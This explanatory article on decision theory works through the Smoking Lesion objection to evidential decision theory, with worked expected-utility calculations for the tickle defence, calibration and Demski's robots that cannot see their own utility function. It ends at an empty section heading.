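# The Smoking Lesion Steelman: Evidential Decision Theory When an Agent Does Not Know Its Own Utility Function

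## What do evidential and causal decision theory say about the Smoking Lesion?

The smoking lesion steelman is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and preferences. A steelman is the strongest repaired version of an initially weak argument, in this case the Smoking Lesion, an objection to evidential decision theory (EDT). EDT is the rule that an agent should choose the act with the best expected results, given that it performs that act. Under the main rival rule, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent considers only what the act would cause. In 2017 Abram Demski rebuilt the objection around robots that act on a utility function they cannot observe. People have since disputed whether ignorance of one's own preferences gives a real reason to prefer CDT to EDT, or whether it can lead followers of either rule to choose badly.

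### Utility, expected utility and conditional probability

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the differences between utilities matter. An agent seldom knows which outcome an act will lead to, so decision theorists calculate the act's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Under both EDT and CDT, the agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility.

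The probabilities have to depend on the act in some way. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that, whether she is going to pass or fail, the evening will be more fun if she doesn't study, so she should not study. This ignores the effect of studying on her chance of passing. Suppose that passing is worth 1 to her if she has studied and 5 if she has not, and that failing is worth -8 if she has studied and -2 if she has not. She is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (-8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (-2) = -0.6.

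The figures of 90% and 20% are conditional probabilities. The probability of B conditional on A, written P(B | A), is the probability that A and B are both true divided by the probability that A is true. Loosely, it is the share of cases with A that also have B. The division is undefined if A has probability zero, which is a problem for an agent that wants to evaluate an act it is certain it will not perform.

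### The two rules

EDT puts ordinary conditional probabilities into the sum:

EU_EDT(a) = Σ P(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Here a is the act, U is the agent's utility function and Σ means "add up over all the possible outcomes". CDT has the same form with one change:

EU_CDT(a) = Σ P(outcome | do(a)) × U(outcome)

The notation do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal models. It represents act a as an outside intervention, so the act is not evidence about its own causes. Anything the act cannot influence keeps the probability it had before.

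For the student the two formulas agree, because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. They can disagree when an act is evidence for something it does not cause. One event is often evidence for another that it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If it lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, although the first toss does not influence the second.

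Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the two kinds of supposition with a watch. Suppose a person has no idea how wealthy she is. If she learns that she owns a Rolex, she should become more confident that she is rich, since mostly rich people buy them. If she instead supposes that she causes herself to own one, she should expect to be poorer, because the watch is expensive. EDT evaluates an act in the first way and CDT in the second.

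*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) also states the difference mechanically, using a method from the statistics of causal inference. The modeller writes one equation for each variable, with the variable's causes on the right-hand side. To intervene on a variable, the modeller deletes its equation and replaces the variable with a constant in all the other equations. As a result, variables further down the causal chain may change, but those further up cannot.

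EDT is attractive because it needs no account of causation, a concept that many philosophers have found obscure, and because it directs the agent to the act it would be most pleased to learn it was going to perform. The appeal of CDT is that deliberation seems to be about making things go well, which is different from receiving good news. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) write in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that EDT favours the act that gives the best distribution over outcomes, while CDT favours the act that gives the best distribution with things outside the agent's control held fixed. They add that, in those terms, it is far from clear that the evidential policy is irrational.

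Causal decision theorists have written their rule in several ways. David Lewis summed over hypotheses about what depends causally on the agent's act, weighting each by its unconditional probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions give equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions. The Smoking Lesion is simple enough that any version works, and the one with do(a) is the easiest to compute.

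### Common causes and screening off

Two things can be correlated without either causing the other if a third thing causes both. In *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, Stern gives the example of ice cream and sunscreen sales, which rise and fall together because of the weather. Once someone knows the weather, ice cream sales provide no further evidence about sunscreen sales, so the weather is said to "screen off" one from the other. In general, A screens off B from C when B gives no further evidence about C once A is known.

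The causal diagram for the Smoking Lesion has the same shape. Its three points are lesion, smoking and cancer. One arrow runs from lesion to smoking and another from lesion to cancer. There is no arrow between smoking and cancer.

Causal influence runs only in the direction of the arrows, but evidence can also run against them. Conditioning on smoking raises the probability that a person has the lesion, and therefore the probability that they will get cancer. The operation do(smoke) instead removes the arrow from the lesion to smoking, which leaves no connection between smoking and cancer.

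EDT and CDT would also both recommend smoking if the agent knew from a scan whether it carried the lesion. The lesion would then screen off smoking from cancer, so P(cancer | act) would be the same for both acts. The two rules disagree only because the agent does not know about one of the causes of its own behaviour.

### The classic case in numbers

The Smoking Lesion story originated with tobacco companies. When it became widely known in the 1950s that smokers have much higher rates of cancer, the companies promoted another explanation, that a genetic disposition might cause both the desire to smoke and the disease. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that the companies assumed people who believed this would carry on smoking. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) credits the philosophical version to Brian Skyrms (1980).

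The Smoking Lesion is a thought experiment in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. The question is whether an agent should smoke if it knows all this and would enjoy smoking, but does not know whether it has the lesion.

Suppose that half of the population has the lesion, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of non-carriers smoke. The lesion always causes cancer, and nothing else does. Cancer lowers utility by 100 and smoking raises it by 10. The payoffs are as follows.

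| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | -90 | 10 |
| Abstain | -100 | 0 |

Smoking is better by 10 in both columns. One act dominates another when it is better in every possible state of the world.

To apply EDT, take a thousand people. Of the 500 carriers, 450 smoke, and of the 500 non-carriers, 50 smoke. That makes 500 smokers, of whom 450 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smoke) is 0.9. Among the 500 abstainers there are 50 carriers, so P(lesion | abstain) is 0.1. An agent that takes these frequencies as its own probabilities gets:

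EU_EDT(smoke) = 0.9 × (-90) + 0.1 × 10 = -80

EU_EDT(abstain) = 0.1 × (-100) + 0.9 × 0 = -10

An agent that follows EDT therefore abstains, and by a wide margin.

Under CDT the probability of having the lesion stays at 0.5 for both acts, because neither act can affect it:

EU_CDT(smoke) = 0.5 × (-90) + 0.5 × 10 = -40

EU_CDT(abstain) = 0.5 × (-100) + 0.5 × 0 = -50

An agent that follows CDT smokes. If a share p of the population carries the lesion, the agent's expected utility is 10 - 100p from smoking and -100p from abstaining, so smoking is better by 10 however common the lesion is.

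The evidential verdict does depend on the statistics. In general, smoking has an evidential expected utility of 10 - 100 × P(lesion | smoke), and abstaining has -100 × P(lesion | abstain). The first is larger only when

P(lesion | smoke) - P(lesion | abstain) < 0.1

With the numbers above, the difference is 0.8. If 55% of carriers and 45% of non-carriers smoked, it would be 0.1, both acts would have an expected utility of -45, and the agent would be indifferent. With any weaker correlation, it would smoke. The threshold is the value of smoking divided by the disutility of cancer, so an agent that cared more about avoiding cancer would abstain at a weaker correlation.

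Most people who consider the case think abstaining is a mistake. The agent is sure that smoking does no harm, so by abstaining it gives up a pleasure and only avoids a bad sign, without lowering its chance of illness. A friend who had seen the agent's scan would advise it to smoke whatever the scan showed, and the agent knows this in advance. Sjölander chose the problem as a running example partly because it appears relatively uncontroversial, and *Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (2023) treats it as the exemplar of a class of problems in which CDT does better than EDT.

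The frequencies describe the population, but an agent usually knows more about itself than that it belongs to that population. Stern notes that the agent has an evidential reason to abstain only if smoking and cancer remain correlated given everything it knows.

### Why the case mattered to defenders of CDT

CDT developed largely in response to Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

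If the agent is 95% confident that the prediction is correct, the evidential expected utility of taking one box is 950,000, against 51,000 for taking both. Causal decision theory favours taking both, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds 1,000 either way. Neal (2026) thinks two-boxing is right in any realistic version, but concedes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

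One-boxers end up richer than two-boxers, which is awkward for CDT. Lewis called the argument from this fact "Why ain'cha rich?". Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out a version by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. They argue that everyone can see that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, so CDT commits its followers to an option that foreseeably does worse.

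Causal decision theorists reply that the one-boxers got their money because of the predictor, not because they chose well. Business class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but flying business class doesn't make them rich. Similarly, for the one-boxers who got a million, the million was already there before they chose, and they would have left with a thousand more if they had taken both boxes.

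Weatherson objects instead that the argument can also be turned against EDT. In his example, the agent sees how a coin lands and then chooses Up or Down. A demon that has predicted the agent's strategy then guesses how the coin landed. The big prize, 400, goes to an agent who chooses Up after heads when the demon guesses wrong. Followers of EDT choose Up after heads and Down after tails, so the demon can infer the coin's result from their choice, and they average 42. Followers of one version of CDT always choose Up, so the demon has to guess blindly, and they average 127. If higher average returns proved a theory correct, each theory would be refuted by the cases where the other earns more.

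Even so, defenders of CDT had good reason to want a case in which they could answer the question "why ain'cha rich?", and the Smoking Lesion looked like one. Smokers in the example average -80 and abstainers -10, but that is because most smokers have the lesion. A fairer test compares followers of different theories who have the lesion equally often. Suppose there are a thousand followers of each theory, and half of each group has the lesion. The followers of CDT all smoke and average -40, while the followers of EDT all abstain and average -50. Five hundred people in each group get cancer, so abstaining has made nobody healthier. In Newcomb's problem the same comparison favours EDT, because the predictor fills the box according to how the agent is going to choose, whereas the lesion does not depend on the agent's choice in any way.

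The case has also been used to argue against one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. *Functional Decision Theory* gives the reasoning roughly as follows: refraining from smoking is clearly irrational, and one-boxing is the same error, since an agent's choice can't fill the box, just as smoking can't cause the lesion. The paper rejects the analogy and holds that the agents who do best take one box and also smoke, so it agrees with CDT on the Smoking Lesion.

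Among the thousand followers of EDT, carriers smoke no more often than anyone else. A population of such agents therefore could not produce the smoking rates of 90% and 10% that led them to abstain, so some critics regard the classic case as ill-posed.

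## Why is the ordinary Smoking Lesion a poor test of evidential decision theory?

EDT's advice to abstain depends on the agent applying the population's smoking rates to itself, and there are two well-known arguments that it should not. The first, the tickle defence, is that the agent can notice its own desire to smoke, and the act then gives it no further evidence about the lesion. The second is that the case is ill-posed.

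### The tickle defence

A "tickle" is something an agent can notice before it acts that reliably indicates a hidden fact. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which you feel a tickle in your left little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once you have checked for the tickle, your choice gives you no further evidence about whether the million is there, so EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

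In the Smoking Lesion the obvious candidate for a tickle is the desire to smoke. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The lesion makes people smoke only by giving them a desire to smoke.
2. The agent can tell whether it has this desire.
3. Among people with the same desire, carriers of the lesion smoke no more often than non-carriers (from 1).
4. Once the agent has taken its desire into account, smoking is no further evidence that it has the lesion (from 2 and 3).
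5. The probability of cancer is therefore the same whether it smokes or abstains, and EDT recommends smoking because it is enjoyable.

The thousand people in the earlier example can illustrate this. Suppose that 495 of the 500 carriers and 55 of the 500 non-carriers feel an urge to smoke. Ten out of every eleven people with the urge give in to it, and nobody else smokes. That makes 450 smokers with the lesion and 50 without it, exactly as before. But among the 550 people who feel the urge, the lesion is equally common in both groups: 450 of the 500 who smoke have it, and so do 45 of the 50 who resist. An agent that knows it has the urge gets:

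EU_EDT(smoke, given the urge) = 0.9 × (-90) + 0.1 × 10 = -80

EU_EDT(abstain, given the urge) = 0.9 × (-100) + 0.1 × 0 = -90

The figure for smoking has not changed, but the figure for abstaining has fallen from -10 to -90, because most abstainers in the population never felt the urge to smoke, and this agent knows that it has.

The argument fails if the urge isn't the only way the lesion causes smoking. Suppose the lesion also weakens willpower, so that 470 of the 495 carriers with the urge give in, but only 30 of the 55 non-carriers do. Then 94% of the people who feel the urge and smoke have the lesion, compared with 50% of those who feel it and resist. Smoking has an expected utility of -84 and abstaining has -50, so according to EDT, an agent that notices its urge but can't judge its own willpower should still abstain. The argument also fails if the agent is unaware of the urge.

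In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Ellery Eells tries to close these gaps with a more general argument. He agrees with causal decision theorists that taking both boxes is correct in Newcomb's problem, but denies that this is a reason to give up EDT. He claims that EDT, properly applied, recommends the same acts as CDT in all the supposed counterexamples, and in general. His argument replaces the bodily sensation with a proposition about the agent's own beliefs and desires, which became known as a metatickle.

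According to *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* (1988), one of the main ideas in his defence is that a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, and that the agent knows this. If so, a lesion can make a rational agent smoke only by giving it beliefs and desires that make smoking look like the best option. An agent that knows what it believes and wants therefore already has all the evidence about the lesion that its choice could give it. The lesion can't act separately through willpower, because a rational agent does whatever its beliefs and desires support.

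Eells originally assumed that a common cause forms a "conjunctive fork" with its effects, meaning roughly that the cause screens off its effects from each other. The Smoking Lesion has this structure by stipulation, but other cases may not. Eells and Sober (1986) defend EDT without this assumption in *Common Causes and Decision Theory*.

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, gave a similar argument in 1981. He held that people act on the beliefs and desires they have at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those they started with. Smoking may be evidence about the lesion when the agent begins to deliberate. By the end, the agent has taken that evidence into account, and the act adds nothing to what it knows about its final state of mind.

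Huttegger finds this appealing but thinks that Eells and Jeffrey were too casual about deliberation. Eells's basic argument does not make clear whether the relevant beliefs and desires are the ones the agent starts with or ones it acquires while deliberating, or how it would acquire them. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* objects instead that even if deliberation did remove all the evidence that has no causal basis, it would not always lead to the right act. Later authors have proved that the two theories agree under certain conditions of self-knowledge, but Eells's claim that they agree in general remains disputed.

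These doubts matter more for Newcomb's problem than for the Smoking Lesion. In the tobacco companies' original story, the genetic disposition causes a desire to smoke, and people can usually tell when they want a cigarette, so it is hard to see why a follower of EDT should abstain.

### The charge that the case is ill-posed

The tickle defence only works for an agent that can observe its own desires. Demski (2017), in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, makes a complaint that does not require this. He considers what would happen if the people with the lesion followed EDT themselves:

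1. A follower of EDT abstains if it believes that smokers are much more likely than abstainers to have the lesion.
2. Followers of EDT with the same beliefs and the same tastes all make the same choice, whether or not they have the lesion.
3. So carriers among them smoke no more often than non-carriers.
4. So smoking is not evidence of the lesion among followers of EDT, and the belief that made them abstain is false of them.

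Demski concludes that the problem is ill-posed.

The statistics are consistent if they describe ordinary people, most of whom have never heard of EDT, but an EDT agent then needs a reason to think they apply to it. If ordinary people with the lesion smoke because they give in to a craving, their behaviour is poor evidence about an agent that calculates expected utilities and concludes that it should abstain.

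Another reply is that the lesion changes people's tastes, so carriers and non-carriers who follow EDT don't all choose alike. This also makes the statistics consistent. However, if the agents can notice their tastes, the tickle defence applies and those who like smoking will smoke. Carriers then smoke more often, but nobody gives up smoking because of that correlation.

The statistics can be true even if the agents choose to abstain, provided the lesion sometimes overrides their decision. Suppose that all thousand people follow EDT, but the lesion takes control of one carrier in ten and makes that person smoke. There are then 50 smokers, all with the lesion, and 950 abstainers, of whom 450 have it. Smoking has an expected utility of -90 and abstaining has about -47, so EDT recommends abstaining, based on statistics that are true of the people who follow it. But the example requires that agents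 can't tell whether the lesion has taken control, so it again depends on something the agent does not know about itself. An agent that knew its reasoning was intact would have no reason to treat smoking for pleasure as a symptom.

### Murder Lesion

The same kind of criticism applies to a well-known objection to CDT. Andy Egan's Murder Lesion (2007) is about Mary, who is deciding whether to shoot a rival. If she shoots, things will go very well for her if she hits and very badly if she misses. She has practised and has a good rifle, so she is fairly sure she would hit. But she knows of a brain lesion that causes both attempted murder and bad aim at the crucial moment, and most people who shoot have it.

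Suppose a hit is worth 10, a miss -10 and not shooting 0, and that people with the lesion always miss while everyone else always hits. Mary thinks there is a 20% chance that she has the lesion, but 90% of shooters have it. CDT keeps the probability at 20%, which gives shooting an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (-10) = 6, so it recommends shooting. EDT uses the 90%, which gives 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (-10) = -8, so it recommends not shooting. Most people agree with EDT here, even setting aside that murder is wrong, because shooting would be a sign that Mary is about to miss. Egan therefore considered the case a counterexample to CDT.

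Demski notes that the paper *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes Murder Lesion as ill-posed for similar reasons. If everybody in Mary's position followed CDT on these beliefs, they would all shoot. Only 20% of them would have the lesion, so most would hit. The claim that most shooters miss would then be false of people who follow CDT, the theory the case is supposed to refute.

Some causal decision theorists have answered Egan differently, arguing that Mary should not act on her initial beliefs. Her growing inclination to shoot is evidence about whether she would miss, and they say CDT should use that evidence. This resembles the tickle defence, but it defends CDT instead of EDT.

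The charge of ill-posedness therefore helps CDT as well as EDT. Someone who dismisses the Smoking Lesion as ill-posed should also be suspicious of Murder Lesion, and can't easily use it as an objection to CDT.

### Lewis's reply

In *Causal Decision Theory* (1981), David Lewis had already considered whether such cases could be unfair to EDT. He argues that the non-causal theory is simpler but does not always give the right answers. He agrees that the tickle defence shows that a Newcomb problem cannot arise for a fully rational agent, if being fully rational includes knowing one's own mind. But he thinks decision theory should also cover partly rational agents, including what they should do and whether their imperfect methods will lead them to the right choice.

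It is reasonable to expect a decision theory to work for agents who don't fully know their own desires. People often misjudge their own motives, so a theory that was correct only for perfectly self-aware agents would be of little use to them. If EDT works only when agents know their own desires, and CDT works even when they don't, that is an advantage for CDT.

Lewis's reply does not make the standard Smoking Lesion a good test of EDT, because "lacks self-knowledge" is too imprecise to calculate with. In the examples above, an EDT agent with the urge to smoke abstains if it has not noticed the urge, smokes if it has noticed the urge and the lesion works in no other way, and abstains if the lesion also affects its willpower. The standard story specifies only that the agent does not know whether it has the lesion, which is true in all three cases.

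A fair test would also have to derive its smoking statistics from the behaviour of agents that follow evidential decision theory, because an agent can be ignorant about itself and still have accurate beliefs about how often agents like it smoke. The test would have to specify which fact the agent doesn't know, how that fact still influences its choice, and why the agent can't detect it from its own inclinations. Demski designed his robots to meet these requirements by having them act on a utility function that their beliefs have no access to.

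### Calibrated decision problems

Demski later tried to state more exactly the charge that the problem is ill-posed. He has written that he set the Smoking Lesion aside for years because it seemed inconsistent. He was troubled that other problems, which seemed perfectly clear to him, have a similar feature.

In Transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes. In one version, the predictor fills the large box only if it expects that the agent would leave the small box behind even after seeing that the large one is empty. An agent that would do this never sees the large box empty, so it can't face the problem as described, just as followers of EDT can't be the people in the Smoking Lesion's statistics.

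Demski distinguishes a decision-point from a decision problem. A decision-point, which is what philosophers usually describe, consists of an agent's beliefs and values at the moment of choice and the acts available to it. The Smoking Lesion is a valid decision-point because the agent's probabilities can obey all the usual axioms. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act, so EDT and CDT each correspond to a procedure.

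A decision problem, in his sense, is a function that takes a decision procedure and returns a world, meaning a record of what happened, including the act. The function may involve chance. It can call the procedure several times with different decision-points, for instance when a predictor works out what the agent would do in a hypothetical situation, but it has no access to the procedure's source code. This definition lets us put EDT or CDT into a problem and calculate what happens. The problem is calibrated for a procedure if the beliefs it supplies to that procedure match what then happens.

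There are two ways to make this precise. *Observation calibration* applies to problems with the form of a memoryless partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard model in which the agent sees only part of the state of the world and chooses on the basis of its current observation. Let P_δ be the actual probabilities when the agent uses procedure δ, and let p_o be the beliefs supplied to it along with observation o. The problem is observation-calibrated for δ if

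p_o(X) = P_δ(X | o)

for every proposition X and every observation o with a probability above zero. The utility estimates must also be accurate in this sense.

*Subjective-state calibration* uses the agent's whole state of belief in place of an observation. Take all the runs of the process in which the procedure receives some state of belief s, and let p_s be the probabilities in that state. The condition is

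p_s(X) = P_δ(X | s occurs in the run).

The definitions give different results when a predictor calls the procedure hypothetically. In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor may ask what the agent would do if it believed that the large box was empty, even though the box will be full. This satisfies observation calibration, because nobody really observes an empty box in such a run, but it violates subjective-state calibration, because the procedure has received a false belief. To satisfy subjective-state calibration, the agent would have to believe only that the box appears empty, and allow for the possibility that it is itself in the predictor's imagination.

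The Smoking Lesion has a single real choice and no predictor, so this difference does not matter. The case is miscalibrated for EDT, for the reason Demski gave in 2017, and also for CDT. If all thousand people follow CDT, they all smoke. They are supposed to believe that half of the population smokes and that 90% of smokers have the lesion, but in fact everyone smokes and 50% of smokers have it. Demski points out that someone who knows they follow CDT either can't believe the statistics or can't believe that the statistics apply to their own case.

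Correcting the error in the statistics changes EDT's recommendation but not CDT's. EDT recommends abstaining only because of the correlation, while CDT recommends smoking whatever the share of carriers.

A calibrated agent gives probability zero to any act it is certain not to perform, and EDT can't evaluate such an act. Demski considers several solutions. EDT could exclude acts with probability zero, but then a badly chosen set of beliefs could force the agent to do anything. Another solution is to require accurate probabilities only for propositions other than acts. The one he describes as good is a "trembling hand", where the agent performs every act with at least some small probability.

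Suppose a thousand followers of EDT try to abstain, but each has a 1% chance of smoking by accident. On average there will be ten smokers, five with the lesion and five without. With accurate beliefs, they find that smoking has an expected utility of -40 and abstaining has -50, so they switch to smoking. If they now have a 1% chance of abstaining by accident, about half of the abstainers will have the lesion, and the expected utilities stay the same, so they keep smoking. In a calibrated version of the classic case, where the lesion has no effect on how people choose, EDT therefore recommends smoking, as CDT does.

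Demski thinks that a problem can only be used to compare two procedures if it is calibrated for both. When a problem is miscalibrated for a procedure, he usually counts that in the procedure's favour, since there is no point in criticising it for mistakes in a situation it will never be in. But he allows that the procedure is sometimes at fault.

One reader had the opposite intuition about his two examples. The Smoking Lesion seemed fairly well defined to this reader because a person with the lesion may have a strong urge to smoke and still resist, which makes the correlation imperfect. In Transparent Newcomb, the predictor is never wrong, so taking both boxes in some circumstances is not even possible. This is a fair point about what a single person can do, but it doesn't remove the inconsistency in the Smoking Lesion. Even an imperfect correlation between the lesion and smoking can't exist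 if everyone follows the same rule with the same result. The tickle defence also returns if the person can feel the urge.

Demski replies that Lewis's demand for advice to partly rational agents comes from treating decision theory as a way of giving advice. An adviser may well have to help people who are confused about their own minds, but someone designing an agent has no reason to build that confusion in. Demski also thinks a theory shouldn't be blamed for bad results when the agent has been given inaccurate beliefs. He admits that real agents can be badly mistaken and that learning from evidence does not guarantee calibration, but he would stop requiring it only in exchange for a more realistic account of what agents can learn. He argues that even agents that can't introspect should learn about their own behaviour over time, which he thinks is enough for the tickle defence.

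This answer is stronger against false beliefs than against ignorance, because an agent can be ignorant and still perfectly calibrated. If half of all robots like smoking, a robot that gives itself a 50% chance of liking it is calibrated but does not know its own preference. Calibration rules out the classic Smoking Lesion, but not an agent whose choices depend on a fact about itself that it cannot observe.

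## What do robots that cannot see their own utility function do?

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski imagines robots with two parts. The epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs about the world. In an EDT robot these are just probabilities, while a CDT robot also has beliefs about what causes what. The decision module contains the robot's utility function and combines it with these probabilities to rank the available acts by the robot's decision rule.

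The robots' epistemic module has no access to their utility function. The robots cannot read their own source code. They also cannot introspect, so the epistemic module cannot observe the decision module's calculations, such as a high score for smoking. This blocks the tickle defence, because the robot has no urge that it could notice before it acts. It can learn about its preferences only from what it does, for example by finding itself smoking and asking what kind of robot would smoke.

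A rough comparison is a forecaster who sends probabilities to a client without knowing what the client wants. The client can act on the forecasts, but if the client's tastes are correlated with the event being forecast, the probabilities won't account for that correlation.

### Why study a badly designed agent?

Demski concedes that this is a bad way to build an agent. He would prefer an example that didn't depend on bad design, but he doesn't have one. He uses the robots as a toy model of any agent that doesn't know an important input to its own decisions. He also thinks the design is a realistic extrapolation of the AI systems of 2017, and not a particularly bad model of one aspect of people's ignorance about their own values, though he doesn't argue for either claim at length. He allows that his conclusions may depend on the details of the model. If they do, the right response might be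 to avoid building such agents rather than to adopt CDT.

The claim about people has some support in psychology. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, divide a person into a mechanism that selects actions and a mechanism that interprets them. In their model, a person cares about a characteristic of their own that they cannot discover by introspection but that their actions may reveal. The person chooses an act partly for its ordinary benefits and partly for the good news it gives about that characteristic.

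They take a 1984 experiment by George Quattrone and Amos Tversky as their prototype. Subjects held a hand in cold water until they could no longer stand the pain. The experimenters then told them about an inborn heart condition that shortens life and can be detected by how exercise changes a person's tolerance of cold. Some subjects heard that exercise increases tolerance in people with a bad heart, and others heard that it decreases it. Everyone then spent a minute on an exercise bike and repeated the test. Most subjects' tolerance changed in the direction that indicated a healthy heart, although how long a person keeps a hand in cold water has no effect on the condition.

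This is close to what an EDT agent does when it gives up smoking to avoid a bad sign. The result is weaker evidence for a division into two modules. The philosopher Alfred Mele explains it as ordinary wishful thinking, in which the desire for good news makes people both shift their tolerance and believe that they aren't doing so. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifts the tolerance must register both the natural level and the faked one, so it does more than bias how the person interprets evidence. Under either explanation, the subjects differ from Demski's robots in that they didn't know the state of their health, rather than what they value.

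*Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, a review of research on self-knowledge, considers how people could fail to know their own "type" when that type helps determine their decisions. One hypothesis it offers for testing is that deciding and self-evaluation happen in separate parts of the self. It compares this to the actor-critic architecture in machine learning, where one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Another of its hypotheses is that people have no well-defined type to discover.

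One reader of Demski's post tried to find an example with a better-designed agent. The agent can attempt a mission that has a utility of 100 if it succeeds and -1,000 if it fails, and it initially gives success a 50% chance. It can first run a computation that will move this probability to either 1% or 99%, but doing so reduces its utility by 10. A CDT agent runs the computation and then attempts the mission only if the probability rises to 99%, which gives an expected utility of 34.5. The reader argued that an EDT agent would be tempted to skip the computation. If it normally attempts the mission only after seeing 99%, then attempting the mission seems to be evidence that the chance of success is 99%, which would give the attempt an expected utility of 89.

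Demski answered that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including the fact that it has not run the computation. An agent that occasionally tried the mission without running the computation would see that it did badly when it did so. The reader accepted that the example rested on a confusion, but thought it still gave a fair idea of how badly designed an agent has to be before EDT and CDT recommend different actions.

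### The case and its payoffs

In the smoking-robots case, a manufacturer has produced two types of robot in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10. Non-smoke-lovers value it at -1, because they get nothing from it and have to pay for something to smoke. Both types value being destroyed at -100.

A hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and leaves every non-smoke-lover alone. The hunter works from a list of serial numbers, and the robots cannot remove or hide their numbers. The robots have never seen the list, so they cannot work out their type from their own numbers. They know everything about the situation except which type they are.

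| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | -90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | -100 | 0 |
| Non-smoke-lover smokes | -101 | -1 |
| Non-smoke-lover abstains | -100 | 0 |

The first two rows are the same as in the classic case, with destruction in place of cancer. Being a smoke-lover corresponds to having the lesion. It leads to destruction and affects whether the robot smokes, but smoking has no effect on the hunter.

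Half of the outcomes in the table can never happen, because the hunter destroys every smoke-lover and never destroys a non-smoke-lover. The robots still have to take these outcomes into account, because their epistemic modules don't know which half of the table applies. A smoke-lover's decision module therefore gives some weight to smoking and surviving, which it values at 10 even though a smoke-lover cannot survive.

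### What each robot calculates

Let L be the fact of being a smoke-lover. Since the hunter destroys all the smoke-lovers and nobody else, the probability of destruction given an act is P(L | act). An EDT smoke-lover uses its own utility function, U_L, and gets:

EU_EDT(smoke) = 10 - 100 × P(L | smoke)

EU_EDT(abstain) = -100 × P(L | abstain)

Smoking comes out ahead only if

P(L | smoke) - P(L | abstain) < 0.1

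For an EDT non-smoke-lover, which uses U_N, the 10 becomes -1. It prefers smoking only if

P(L | smoke) - P(L | abstain) < -0.01

Smokers would have to be less likely than abstainers to be smoke-lovers, by more than one percentage point.

Both types use the same probabilities, because their epistemic modules are identical. They differ only in the number that their decision modules attach to smoking. The self-signalling model has the same structure. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec write the total utility of a choice x as

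V(x, θ°) = u(x, θ°) + λ Σ v(θ) × P(θ | x)

where θ° is the person's actual hidden characteristic, u is the ordinary benefit of the choice, v is how good or bad it would be to discover that the characteristic is θ, and λ is the weight of such discoveries. The ordinary benefit depends on the true characteristic, while the rest of the sum depends on what the choice reveals about it. Setting λ at 1, u at 10 for smoking and 0 for abstaining, and v at -100 for smoke-lovers and 0 for everyone else gives exactly the EDT smoke-lover's calculation.

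But the two formulas mean different things. In the human model, v measures the pleasure or pain of finding something out, so a person who arranges to receive good news does feel better. In the robots' case, the -100 stands for destruction, which happens to every smoke-lover regardless of what it has found out.

CDT robots keep the probability of being a smoke-lover at 0.5 for both acts. A smoke-lover's expected utility is 10 - 50 = -40 from smoking and -50 from abstaining, so it smokes. A non-smoke-lover's is -51 from smoking and -50 from abstaining, so it abstains. The margins of 10 and 1 would be the same at any other probability, as in the classic case.

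### Robots that average over possible preferences

An agent that doesn't know what it values could also take its uncertainty into account directly, by considering each utility function it might have and weighting it by its probability. Johannes Treutlein, in a comment on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, gives the formula for an agent of this kind. In the notation used here, with N for being a non-smoke-lover, it is:

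EU(a) = P(L | a) × E[U_L | a, L] + P(N | a) × E[U_N | a, N]

The first expectation is a smoke-lover's utility from the act, and the second is a non-smoke-lover's. With equal numbers of each type, smoking has an expected utility of 0.5 × (-90) + 0.5 × (-1) = -45.5, and abstaining has an expected utility of 0.5 × (-100) + 0.5 × 0 = -50, so smoking is better by 4.5.

Both types of robot would do this calculation and reach the same answer, so all of them would smoke, including the half that get nothing from it. Smoking would then be no evidence of being a smoke-lover, which is why the formula can use 0.5 for both acts, and EDT and CDT would agree. If smoke-lovers are a share n of the population, the expected utility of smoking is higher than that of abstaining by 11n - 1. All the robots therefore smoke if more than one in eleven are smoke-lovers, and otherwise all of them abstain. The method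 also assumes that the two utility functions are on a common scale, so that 10 units for one type can outweigh 1 unit for the other.

Demski's robots don't average in this way. A smoke-lover's decision module uses U_L alone, which is why the two types can behave differently. Treutlein thinks this mismatch between the probabilities and the utilities causes the trouble in the case, but that is disputed.

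### Two patterns that cannot last

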